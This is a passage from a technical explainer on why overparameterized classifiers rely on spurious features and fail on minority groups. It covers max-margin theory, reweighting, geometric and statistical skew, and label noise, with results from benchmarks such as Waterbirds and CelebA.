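$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core feature, the second is the effect of the attribute, and the third is how common the label is. The group counts are enough to calculate the second and third.

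| Group | Share of training set with this label | Effect of the attribute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 14.9% are blond | × 0.136 for being a man | 2.0% of men are blond |
| Waterbirds on land | 23.2% are waterbirds | × 0.068 for being on land | 1.6% of birds on land are waterbirds |

The rarity of the label and the effect of gender each reduce the probability for blond men about sevenfold. For waterbirds on land, the background reduces it far more than the label does.

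If the rarity of blond hair is part of the problem, balancing the two labels should help on CelebA even without using gender. Yang and colleagues tested this by sampling each label equally often during training, with no group labels for training or model selection. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA, but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds.

This result makes the majority fraction a less convincing explanation for CelebA. Sampling the labels equally raises the majority fraction from 55% to about 71%, because it increases the share of blond women. In the simulation, raising the fraction increased worst-group error, but on CelebA it came with a large improvement. The share of blond men also rose, from 0.9% to about 2.9% of the sampled pictures, which seems a likelier reason for the gain.

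The size of that gain depends on the set-up. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also sampled each class label equally often, but they used group labels to choose their settings. Their worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 82.9%, compared with 79.7% under ERM, a difference within the variation between their runs.

A narrower version of the counting argument could still apply to CelebA. A network that classified men as not blond by default would have to memorize only the 1,387 blond men. But it would still need to recognize hair color in the 94,509 women, so it could not ignore the core feature. It might require stronger evidence of blond hair in a man than in a woman, much as the mixed rule does in the simulation.

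A modified version of CelebA described in *HSFM* (2026), a paper on a method for improving worst-group accuracy, would allow a fairer test. The training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men and 100 people in each of the other two groups, so its majority fraction is 98% and, as in the simulation, its two minority groups are equally small. Training reweighted networks of increasing width on this set and on versions with other group sizes would show whether the majority fraction has the same effect on real faces as on synthetic data.

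## Why would a classifier with no training errors memorize the minority?

Many classifiers can fit every training example, so zero training error does not explain why a large model learns one that fails on the minority. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to the size of the model's weights. In a simple linear model, training finds the smallest weights that fit all the data, and memorizing a small minority takes smaller weights than memorizing every example whose core feature is misleading. Their proof covers an extreme version of the problem, and applying it to image networks is an extrapolation.

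### A linear model with room to memorize

As in the simulation, each example has a label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, both +1 or −1. The input now consists of one core number, one spurious number and *N* noise numbers:

$$x_{\text{core}}\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\sigma^2_{\text{core}}),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\mid a\sim\mathcal{N}(a,\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N}I_N\right)$$

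The noise numbers contain no information about the label or the attribute. Dividing their variance by *N* keeps the squared length of each example's noise vector close to $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, however many noise numbers there are.

When *N* is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal. The dot product of two of them is a sum of *N* small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/\sqrt{N}$. If *N* is a million, that is a thousandth of a noise vector's squared length. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to a classifier's weights can therefore change its output for that example and hardly affect its output for any other.

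The classifier is a logistic regression with no penalty on large weights. It computes a score and predicts the score's sign:

$$w\cdot x=w_{\text{core}}x_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{spu}}x_{\text{spu}}+w_{\text{noise}}\cdot x_{\text{noise}}$$

Here *N* plays the role of model size. When *N* is zero, the classifier has only two weights and cannot memorize anything.

This model simplifies the random-features simulation, in which the average of the 100 core coordinates also had a variance of 1. Sagawa and colleagues found that the two had similar worst-group error when the models were large. The errors differed when the models were small, because a few random features cannot capture the core feature well, whereas the linear model receives it directly.

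### Why training leads to the largest margin

The margin of an example is its label times its score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. If there are many more noise numbers than examples, some choice of weights gives every training example a positive margin. The data are then linearly separable, and any weights that do this are called a separator. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) gives the same reasoning for linear models with far more dimensions than examples.

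The logistic loss on an example with margin *m* is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is always above zero. Doubling a separator's weights doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so no finite weights minimize the total. As training continues, the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, presents this as a standard result. Only the direction affects predictions, since scaling the weights does not change the sign of any score.

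If two separators have weight vectors of length 1, and their smallest margins on any training example are 0.2 and 0.1, multiplying both vectors by 100 raises those margins to 20 and 10. For a large margin m, the logistic loss is almost exactly e^(−m), so the second separator has a loss of about e^(−10) on its worst example. That is about 22,000 times e^(−20), the first separator's largest loss on any example. Even if the first separator had a loss of e^(−20) on each of 1,000 training examples, its direction would still give the lower total loss.

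Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, use this argument to prove a general result. They add a penalty on large weights and let its strength shrink to zero. In the limit, the solution is the max-margin classifier, the separator of length 1 with the largest smallest margin:

$$\hat w^{\text{mm}}=\arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)$$

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that ordinary gradient descent reaches the same limit without a penalty. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the remaining losses, and the examples with the smallest margins soon account for nearly all of the total loss. These examples, called support vectors, determine the direction the weights converge to, regardless of the starting weights.

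The max-margin classifier is also the separator with the smallest weights, once all separators are put on a common scale. Suppose every separator is multiplied by whatever number makes its smallest margin exactly 1. The separator with a smallest margin of 0.2 then has length 5, and the one with 0.1 has length 10. In general, a smallest margin of *γ* gives a length of 1/*γ*, so the largest margin corresponds to the shortest vector:

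$$\hat w^{\text{minnorm}}=\arg\min_{w}\ \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{for every } i$$

### Why reweighting then changes nothing

The group weights do not appear in this formula. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why with a simple case in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a whole-number weight, such as 3, has the same effect as including three copies of it, and the extra copies only repeat a requirement that the separator already meets.

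The same conclusion follows from the shape of the loss. Multiplying e^(−m) by a weight *k* gives

$$k\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln k)}$$

so the weight has the effect of subtracting a fixed amount, ln *k*, from the margin. On Waterbirds, the 62-fold difference between the largest and smallest weights is equivalent to a difference in margin of about 4.1. That is a large difference early in training, when margins are around 1 or 2, but a negligible one when they are in the hundreds. In the limit, reweighting and ERM produce the same classifier. This fits the Waterbirds experiment, in which large models had almost the same worst-group error with and without reweighting.

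Importance weights still matter when the data are not separable. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove this for linear models in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They divide the data into a separable part and a non-separable part, and show that the weights determine the solution only on the non-separable part.

The loss function matters too. Wang and colleagues replace the exponential tail of the logistic loss with one that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/*m* for margin *m*. Giving an example a weight of 4 is then equivalent to dividing its margin by 4, an effect that does not fade as margins grow. They prove that the limiting classifier depends on the weights even though it still fits every training example. In their experiments on CelebA and an imbalanced set of other photographs, this loss consistently outperformed the reweighted standard loss, by as much as 9%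 in test accuracy. Reweighting therefore fails because of the combination of the standard loss and interpolation, not because of extra capacity alone.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the negative result to a broad class of methods for choosing the weights, including variants of distributionally robust optimization, the family that group DRO belongs to. The result covers overparameterized linear models and wide neural networks.

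### The cost of memorizing one example

The linear model makes it possible to say exactly what memorization is. Sagawa and colleagues write the noise part of the weights as a sum over the training examples:

$$w_{\text{noise}}=\sum_i\alpha_i\,x^{(i)}_{\text{noise}}$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ measures how much of example *i*'s noise vector the weights contain. The minimum-norm separator has no noise component outside the span of the training noise vectors, because a component orthogonal to all of them would increase the norm of the weights without changing any training margin.

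Because the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, the term for example *i* adds about $y_i\alpha_i\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to that example's margin and almost nothing to the others. They define the example as memorized if $|\alpha_i|$ is at least $\gamma^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, for a chosen constant *γ*. In the proof they set $\gamma^2$ to 0.9, so an example counts as memorized if its own noise supplies at least nine tenths of the required margin of 1. This definition is exact, but it relies on a separation between features and noise that photographs do not have.

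Suppose that the core and spurious features together leave an example short of the required margin by an amount *g*. Its noise vector has to supply the rest, so $|\alpha_i|$ must be $g/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. This adds $\alpha_i^2\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, or $g^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, to the squared norm of the weights. Treating the noise vectors as exactly orthogonal, the smallest possible squared norm for a given pair of core and spurious weights is

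$$\|w\|^2= w_{\text{core}}^2+w_{\text{spu}}^2+\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}\sum_i\max\!\big(0,\;1-y_i(w_{\text{core}}x^{(i)}_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{spu}}x^{(i)}_{\text{spu}})\big)^2$$

The sum, divided by $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, is the memorization cost. Every example has equal weight in it, regardless of group, so a very large reweighted model is in effect a two-feature classifier trained without reweighting, with the squared shortfall as its loss.

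### Comparing the two features

Sagawa and colleagues first compare two kinds of separator, one that ignores the core feature and one that ignores the spurious feature.

Their Proposition 1 gives an upper bound for the spurious-only kind. They assume so little spurious noise that $x_{\text{spu}}$ is within 0.2 of *a* for every training example. A spurious weight of 1.3125 then gives each majority example a margin of at least 1.05, so none needs memorizing. For a minority example, the margin can be as low as −1.575. The shortfall is then 2.575, and the proof allows for 2.61 to leave some slack. The squared norm is therefore at most about

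$$1.3125^2+\frac{2.61^2\,n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $n_{\text{min}}$ is the number of minority examples. Adding majority examples does not increase this bound.

Proposition 2 gives a lower bound for the core-only kind. If the core noise variance is at least 1, the core feature has the wrong sign for at least about 16% of examples in every group. A positive core weight gives these examples a negative margin, and making the weight larger only makes the margin more negative. Each one therefore has a shortfall of more than 1. Ignoring sampling error, the squared norm is at least about

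$$\frac{0.16\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where *n* is the total number of training examples. (A negative core weight would do worse still.) One cost grows with the size of the minority and the other with the size of the whole training set, so a small enough minority makes the spurious-only separator the shorter of the two.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, 50 of 1,000 training examples are in the minority groups. The core noise variance is 1, the spurious noise is zero, and each noise vector has squared length 10. Memorizing an example that is short of margin 1 by *g* then adds *g*²/10 to the squared norm of the weights.

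With a spurious weight *s* between 0 and 1 and no core weight, each majority example is short by 1 − *s* and each minority example by 1 + *s*. The squared norm is

$$s^2+\frac{950(1-s)^2+50(1+s)^2}{10}$$

Its minimum is at *s* = 180/202, or about 0.891. The weight contributes 0.79, the 950 majority examples 1.13 and the 50 minority examples 17.88, for a total of 19.8.

With a core weight *c* and no spurious weight, an example's margin is *c*(1 + *z*), where *z* is its core noise, a standard normal variable. The expected squared norm is

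$$c^2+100\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-c(1+z))^2\big]$$

The minimum is at *c* ≈ 0.66, where the average squared shortfall is about 0.462. Memorization then contributes 46.2 to a total of about 46.7, more than twice the total when using only the spurious feature. Ignoring both features and memorizing all 1,000 examples would give a total of 100.

The core-only squared norm is 46.7 regardless of the size of the minority. If a fraction *q* of the 1,000 examples is in the minority, the smallest spurious-only squared norm is about 100 − 99(1 − 2*q*)². This reaches 46.7 when *q* is about 13%, so the core-only separator has the smaller norm when there are more than about 133 minority examples. The simple count in the previous section gave a threshold of about 16% because it weighted every memorized example equally.

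Neither of these is the true optimum, which can use both features:

| Separator | Core weight | Spurious weight | Squared norm | Examples memorized | Error on new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature only | 0 | 0.89 | 19.8 | 50 | 100% |
| Core feature only | 0.66 | 0 | 46.7 | About 200 | 16% |
| Best use of both | 0.42 | 0.80 | 14.6 | About 47 | 82% |

The best separator uses the core feature considerably, so it can fit some minority examples without memorizing them. But its weight on the spurious feature is nearly twice as large as its weight on the core feature, so it still misclassifies most new minority examples, compared with only about 0.2% of new majority examples. In this model, then, a classifier that memorizes the minority underuses the core feature but need not ignore it entirely. The same seemed true of the large Waterbirds models.

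With the random-features simulation's group sizes and noise levels, the same formula predicts an error of about 58% on new minority examples, near the observed plateau of about 55%.

A small ERM model relies on the spurious feature even though it cannot memorize. With *N* = 0 and plenty of data in the same proportions, ERM learns the mixed rule from the previous section, with a spurious weight about 1.5 times the core weight and a minority error of 68%. In the same setting, reweighted logistic regression gives the spurious feature a weight of zero and has a minority error of 16%.

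### What Theorem 1 proves

The comparison of two separators leaves open whether some mixture of the features would protect the minority. Theorem 1 rules this out under the following conditions:

- The majority fraction is at least 1 − 1/2001.
- There are at least 100 minority examples.
- The core noise variance is at least 1.
- The spurious noise variance is at most 1/(16 log(100 *n*_maj)), where *n*_maj is the number of majority examples.
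- The squared noise length, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, is at most *n*_maj/600².

Under these conditions, for any *N* above some threshold, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. This holds for reweighting and ERM, since both lead to that classifier.

The second half of the theorem concerns reweighted logistic regression with no noise features (*N* = 0). The majority fraction is exactly 1 − 1/2001, the core noise variance is 1 and the spurious noise is zero. As the numbers of majority and minority examples both grow without limit, the worst-group error is below 1/4. Adding enough noise features to the same kind of data therefore raises the worst-group error from a reasonable level to worse than guessing.

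The proof of the first half starts with an upper limit on the norm of the best separator, which cannot exceed the norm of the spurious-only separator. Each memorized majority example adds to the norm, so the best separator can memorize at most 1 in 200 majority examples.

The second step shows what this limit implies for new minority examples. A separator that memorizes so few majority examples has to rely on the spurious feature to classify the many whose core feature is misleading. On a minority example, the same spurious weight pushes the score the wrong way. Leaving out small corrections, the proof relates the worst-group error to *δ*, the fraction of majority examples memorized:

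$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}})\;\ge\;-\Phi^{-1}(\delta)-\frac{2}{\sigma_{\text{core}}}$$

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. After allowing for sampling error, the proof uses *δ* = 0.006, which makes the first term on the right about 2.51. The second term subtracts at most 2, leaving at least 0.51. Φ(0.51) is about 0.70, so the worst-group error would be at least about 70% before the remaining corrections, which lower the guarantee to 67%.

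These conditions differ greatly from those of the image datasets. A majority fraction of 1 − 1/2001 means 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, so 100 minority examples require about 200,000 examples in all. At that size, the spurious noise variance can be at most about 0.004. Waterbirds is about 40 times smaller and has 19 majority images per minority image. CelebA is closer in size, but its majority fraction is just 55%.

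The proof also requires an unrealistic number of noise features, *N*. It needs *N* to be large enough that every dot product between noise vectors is below $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n^6$. Typical dot products shrink only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so *N* must be at least about *n*¹², which is more than 10⁶³ for 200,000 examples.

The proof needs these conditions, but the effect can occur in data that is far from meeting them. The worked example violates several. It has only 19 majority examples per minority example, and its squared noise length of 10 is thousands of times the theorem's limit for a training set of that size. Its minimum-norm separator still misclassifies 82% of new minority examples. But the theorem gives no guarantee for data like Waterbirds, where the outcome depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

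### From the linear model to neural networks

According to the theory, group weights stop mattering in large models, and the resulting classifier relies on the spurious feature. The first claim has much more support than the second outside the linear model.

The first claim is nearly a theorem for the Waterbirds experiment. The logistic regression had a penalty on large weights of just 10⁻⁹, and the result of Rosset and colleagues applies to such a model whatever the photographs look like, though only in the limit of no penalty. The second claim has no such guarantee, because the random features mix information about the bird, the background and incidental details, with no separate set of noise numbers for memorizing individual pictures.

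Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to a deep network only if gradient descent trains a single layer and each ReLU eventually stops switching between zero and nonzero output for each training example. This extension doesn't cover the CelebA networks, because every layer changed during training. Soudry and colleagues also show that Adam, an alternative to gradient descent, can lead to a different separator.

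Even where the theorem applies, training approaches the limit very slowly. The distance to the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. Xu and colleagues find that the weights affect how fast training approaches the limit, so a network that stops early may still show the weights' influence. The CelebA networks trained for only 50 passes through the data.

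Experiments suggest that the weights' influence fades in practice. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but after 1,000 passes most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, and when they trained with Adam. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a similar pattern on the same image dataset. These experiments weighted classes and had no designated spurious feature, so they support only the first claim.

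Byrd and Lipton also found that penalizing large network parameters restored some of the example weights' influence, as did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values during training. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The CelebA networks used batch normalization and a weak penalty, so their group weights may have kept some influence, yet the largest networks had worst-group errors above 60%. When Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty 1,000 times stronger, the large reweighted networks no longer fit all their training pictures, and their worst-group error was much lower, as the theory predicts.

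The second claim has less support, but some theory now covers nonlinear problems. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) concerns labels that depend on whether two inputs agree, a rule that no linear classifier can represent. As its title indicates, it proves that stochastic gradient descent prioritizes a spurious feature that offers a shortcut. Such a preference could arise from the order in which a network learns its features, even if the amount of memorization each feature would require plays no role.

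In Theorem 1, the preference for memorizing the minority depends on the core feature being noisy. Proposition 2 holds only because the core feature is misleading for a fixed share of all examples. If the core feature had no noise, there would be no such examples to memorize.

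## Does the explanation hold when the core feature is perfect?

In the linear model, the core feature is at a disadvantage only because it is noisy. But a bird's shape arguably determines whether it is a waterbird, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate but complex core rule may exist. Later models make the core feature perfect and still produce classifiers that rely on the spurious feature. Each model puts the core feature at a disadvantage in some other way, such as through hard examples or a small scale, which is harder to check in real photographs than noise.

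### Removing the noise

In the earlier worked example, the minimum-norm separator misclassified 82% of new minority examples. If the core noise is zero and everything else stays the same, the minimum-norm separator has a core weight of about 0.95 and a spurious weight of about 0.04. It memorizes no training examples and correctly classifies nearly all new minority examples. The original mechanism therefore depends on the noise, at least with these numbers.

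When the core feature is noisy, a classifier may also use the spurious feature simply because the most accurate rule for such data, the mixed rule described earlier, uses both. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, raise this objection to several earlier models, including that of Sagawa and colleagues. They point out that classifiers rely on spurious features even where the core feature seems fully predictive, as in Waterbirds and CelebA.

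To look for a more basic cause, they study only tasks that ought to be easy. These tasks meet five conditions:

1. Some classifier that uses only the core features makes no errors.
2. The core features have the same distribution in training and testing.
3. Among examples with the same label, the core and spurious features are independent. Once you know that a picture shows a camel, the sand behind it tells you nothing more about the camel's shape.
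4. The spurious feature is a single number that is either +*B* or −*B* in training.
5. The core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates of the input.

Each condition removes a different cause of failure. For example, the third condition does not hold if the core and spurious numbers always add up to 1 for one label and −1 for the other. The max-margin classifier then uses their sum, even if the core number alone would identify every label.

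The simplest easy task has one core number, equal to the label *y*, and one spurious number, equal to *yB* for the majority and −*yB* for the minority. All the data then sit on four points. With weights $w_{\text{core}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$, the margins are

$$\text{majority: } w_{\text{core}}+B\,w_{\text{spu}},\qquad \text{minority: } w_{\text{core}}-B\,w_{\text{spu}}$$

Any spurious weight raises one of these margins and lowers the other by the same amount. The core weight would then have to grow to keep both margins at 1 or more, so the shortest weight vector has a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of zero. The number of examples at each point makes no difference, so the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight even with a thousand cows on grass and a single cow on sand.

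This is awkward for anyone who wants to explain the failures on photographs, because the four points look like a fair sketch of Waterbirds.

### Geometric skew

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the sketch overlooks differences in difficulty among real examples of a class. They trained max-margin classifiers on random features of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The more images a classifier had to fit, the larger its weights had to be. They found the same with two classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They do not explain the growth, but they suspect that a larger sample contains rarer and harder examples.

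If weights grow in this way, fitting only the minority through the core features is much cheaper than fitting everything through them. Let $v_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest set of core weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Let $v_{\text{min}}$ be the shortest set that gives every minority example a margin of at least 1 and puts no majority example on the wrong side. A classifier can then fit all the data in two ways:

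- It can use $v_{\text{all}}$ and ignore the spurious feature, at a squared norm of $\|v_{\text{all}}\|^2$.
- It can give the spurious feature a weight of 1/*B* and use core weights of $2v_{\text{min}}$. The spurious feature alone gives each majority example a margin of 1. It gives each minority example a margin of −1, and the core weights add at least 2, which brings the total to at least 1. The squared norm is $1/B^2+4\|v_{\text{min}}\|^2$.

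Suppose *B* is 1, $v_{\text{all}}$ has length 10 and $v_{\text{min}}$ has length 2. The core-only classifier then has a squared norm of 100, and the one that uses the shortcut has a squared norm of 17. On the four-point task both vectors have length 1, so the squared norm is 1 for the core-only classifier and 5 for the one that uses the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the lengths of the two vectors a geometric skew.

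The best classifier may be neither of these, but it must rely heavily on the spurious feature. If its spurious weight is *s*, the core weights must supply a margin of at least 1 − *s* on every majority example. Fitting the majority requires core weights nearly as long as fitting every example does, so their length is at least about 10(1 − *s*). The whole classifier can be no longer than √17, or about 4.1, so *s* must be at least about 0.59. Reversing an example's spurious feature then changes its margin by 2*s*, or at least about 1.18, which is enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1.

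The general theorem puts loose bounds on the spurious weight in terms of the ratio $\kappa=\|v_{\text{min}}\|/\|v_{\text{all}}\|$. For *B* = 1 and leaving out small corrections, they are

$$1-2\sqrt{\kappa}\ \le\ w_{\text{spu}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\kappa}-1$$

As the minority shrinks, κ approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. If the minority grows to match the majority and becomes about as hard to fit as the whole set, κ rises toward 1 and the upper bound falls toward 0. This agrees with the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, in which large models hurt worst-group accuracy more at higher majority fractions.

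It is unclear whether this is memorization. The MNIST classifiers had 50,000 random features and at most 6,400 training images, so they could fit a digit through the details of its pen strokes. The "core" coordinates here hold everything about the digit, including its peculiarities. If weights grow because hard digits need individual adjustments, then the extra norm comes from memorization. But the theorem uses only the lengths of the vectors, so the proof holds whether or not $v_{\text{min}}$ would classify new minority examples well. Nagarajan and colleagues describe their results as agnostic about overparameterization, so the geometric skew does not support the claim that greater capacity lowers worst-group accuracy.

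### Tests on digits, photographs and health data

In the MNIST test, the team added one spurious coordinate to the 50,000 random features and set it to +100 or −100, about a tenth of the length of the other features. They varied how often it agreed with the label in training, from half the time to always. In the test data, it always disagreed with the label. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose. The result was similar for the two CIFAR-10 classes.

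Deep networks don't have a margin as simple as a linear classifier's, so the team measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. For a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this distance grew with the number of training images. (With one training method the ResNet's distance leveled off, which the team attributes to a shrinking step size.) The team then drew colored lines on CIFAR-10 pictures from all ten classes. In training, the color matched the class for half of the pictures and was one of the other nine colors for the rest. When the team changed the colors at test time, the ResNet's accuracy dropped by at least about 10 percentage points. A geometric skew would be expected to cause such a drop, but only by analogy, because the theorem covers linear classifiers.

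One experiment used pictures of cats and dogs in which color was uncorrelated with the label. All but 0.1% of the pictures were tinted bluish, and the rest greenish. A ResNet trained on about 18,000 of them lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when every test picture was greenish. The proposed explanation is that the difference between the blue and green channels is itself a copy of the picture, with one sign in bluish pictures and the opposite sign in greenish ones. A rule based on that difference fits all but about 20 of the training pictures. The drop in accuracy was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were greenish.

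The most telling test used tabular data on obesity, which records people's height, weight and habits. The team trained linear classifiers to separate the lower levels of obesity from the higher ones. On the original data, a max-margin classifier gave almost no weight to whether someone used public transport and made no mistakes on the test set, so the other features were sufficient. The team then picked a biased training set in which public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The classifier trained on this set correctly classified 99.5% of the test cases where public transport agreed with the label, but only 57.2% of those where it disagreed.

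This classifier had 20 features for 591 people, far too few to fit arbitrary labels for all of them. But 20 features are enough to fit the labels of almost any ten people in many ways, most of which need not work for anyone else. A model can therefore underuse a perfect core feature if it is large relative to the number of exceptions, even if it is not large relative to the whole training set.

### Statistical skew

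The geometric skew concerns the classifier that training approaches in the limit. Real training stops before that limit, and Nagarajan and colleagues show that this causes a different problem, which they call a statistical skew. It appears even on the four-point task, where the limiting classifier is harmless.

At the start of training, every example has the same loss and therefore the same influence on the weights. All examples push the core weight up. Majority examples also push the spurious weight up, while minority examples push it down. With a majority fraction *p* and *B* = 1, the spurious weight therefore initially grows 2*p* − 1 times as fast as the core weight, or 90% as fast when *p* = 0.95. Later steps could correct this, but they are small because the losses are small by then.

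For the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss, the weights after training time *t* have an exact formula:

$$w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{spu}}=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{spu}}=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big)$$

With *p* = 0.95, the spurious weight is 62% of the core weight at *t* = 10, 24% at *t* = 1,000 and 11% at *t* = 1,000,000. With *p* = 0.5, the spurious weight is always zero. The team also proves that, for any easy task without a geometric skew, the spurious feature's relative influence fades only as 1/ln *t*, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

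This leftover reliance causes no errors on the four points, because the minority margin, the second expression above, is positive as soon as training begins. Errors would appear only if the spurious feature became stronger at test time, or if some examples had a much weaker core feature than others.

Copying an example does not change the max-margin classifier, so the team used duplication to isolate the effect in neural networks. They built a balanced control set with two versions of every image, one with an agreeing spurious feature and one with a disagreeing one. Then they duplicated the agreeing versions until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. A fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the spurious feature after training on the duplicated set. The ResNet was not completely robust even after training on the control set, which has neither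 skew. The team suspects causes specific to how networks learn their features.

Reweighting balances the groups' influence from the first training step, so it should remove the statistical skew. It doesn't correct a geometric skew, because it leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. The large reweighted models that Sagawa and colleagues trained still had poor worst-group accuracy, which suggests that stopping training too soon was not the only cause.

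### Wrong labels

Even if a bird's shape determines its true label, the label in the dataset may be wrong, and Waterbirds is known to contain such errors. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) therefore keep the core feature perfect but flip a fraction η of the training labels at random. They also drop the assumption that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. As in the original linear model, each example has many noise features that a classifier can use to memorize it.

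Let γ be the share of examples whose spurious feature agrees with the true label, and compare a rule that uses only the core feature with one that uses only the spurious feature. On majority examples the two rules make the same predictions, so both have to memorize the same flipped labels. They differ only on the *n*(1 − γ) minority examples. There, the core rule has to memorize the flipped examples, and the spurious rule has to memorize the rest:

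$$\underbrace{n(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)}_{\text{spurious rule}}-\underbrace{n(1-\gamma)\,\eta}_{\text{core rule}}=n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

For 1,000 examples and γ = 0.95, the counts are as follows.

| Flipped labels | Core rule memorizes | Spurious rule memorizes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 25% | 250 | 275 | 25 |
| 40% | 400 | 410 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 0 |

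Label noise increases the memorization required by both rules but narrows the gap between them. The spurious rule never requires less memorization than the core rule, so the amount of memorization alone cannot explain why training would favor the spurious rule. In the original model, the spurious rule did require less memorization when the minority was small.

Something else has to tip the balance, and Qiao and Low assume that it is the cost of the core weights themselves. Write $A_{\text{core}}$ for the squared norm that the core rule spends on its core weights, $A_{\text{spu}}$ for what the spurious rule spends on its spurious weights, and *C* for the average cost of memorizing one example. Their theorem states that the spurious rule has the smaller total norm, with high probability, if

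$$A_{\text{core}}-A_{\text{spu}}\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

If *C* is 0.1, the penalty on the core weights in the table's example must exceed the penalty on the spurious weights by at least 5 when no labels are wrong, 4 when 10% are wrong and 2.5 when 25% are. Label noise therefore lowers this threshold, which the data may or may not meet. More training examples raise it if the other quantities stay fixed.

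The theorem compares only the pure spurious rule and the pure core rule. If the spurious rule fits the training data with a smaller norm, training will not produce the pure core rule, but it may well produce a mixture of the two, and the theorem does not give that mixture's error on new minority examples.

Qiao and Low's simulations partly fill that gap. They used 1,000 training examples, only 10 of them in the minority, with five core coordinates, five spurious coordinates and 3,000 noise features. Each core coordinate had a noise variance of 0.25, so the average of the five almost never had the wrong sign. Without label noise, the classifier labeled new minority examples almost perfectly, despite the 99% correlation and ample capacity to memorize the training data. As Qiao and Low flipped more labels, the error rose much faster on minority examples than on majority examples. Adding training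 data reduced both errors.

One reason may be that only the 10 minority examples distinguish the two features. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, two or three of those examples support the spurious feature. The norms also shifted as expected. When the labels were clean, a classifier restricted to the spurious feature had a larger norm than one restricted to the core feature, but when they were noisy, it tended to have a smaller one. The theorem does not obviously account for that reversal, because the simulation made the two features equally noisy and gave them the same number of coordinates, so nothing in its design implies that core weights should require a larger norm.

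### Label noise on real benchmarks

On colored digits, where color is the spurious feature and its correlation with the label mostly reverses at test time, label noise had the predicted effect. The test accuracy of an ERM network fell from 97.1% with clean labels to 77.8% with 10% of the labels flipped and 39.5% with 25% flipped. An accuracy of 39.5% is worse than guessing, so the network was following the color.

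Results on photographs were less clear. Qiao and Low fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA, sampling the four groups equally. They also made versions, marked here with a plus sign, that mix the groups into two batches so ERM could not balance all four. The table gives accuracy before and after they flipped 10% of the labels.

| Dataset | Worst group, clean | Worst group, 10% flipped | Average, clean | Average, 10% flipped |
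|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 61.4% | 91.9% | 63.6% |
| CelebA | 88.1% | 63.1% | 93.5% | 67.2% |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5% | 64.6% | 90.3% | 73.5% |
| CelebA+ | 71.7% | 65.4% | 91.9% | 76.2% |

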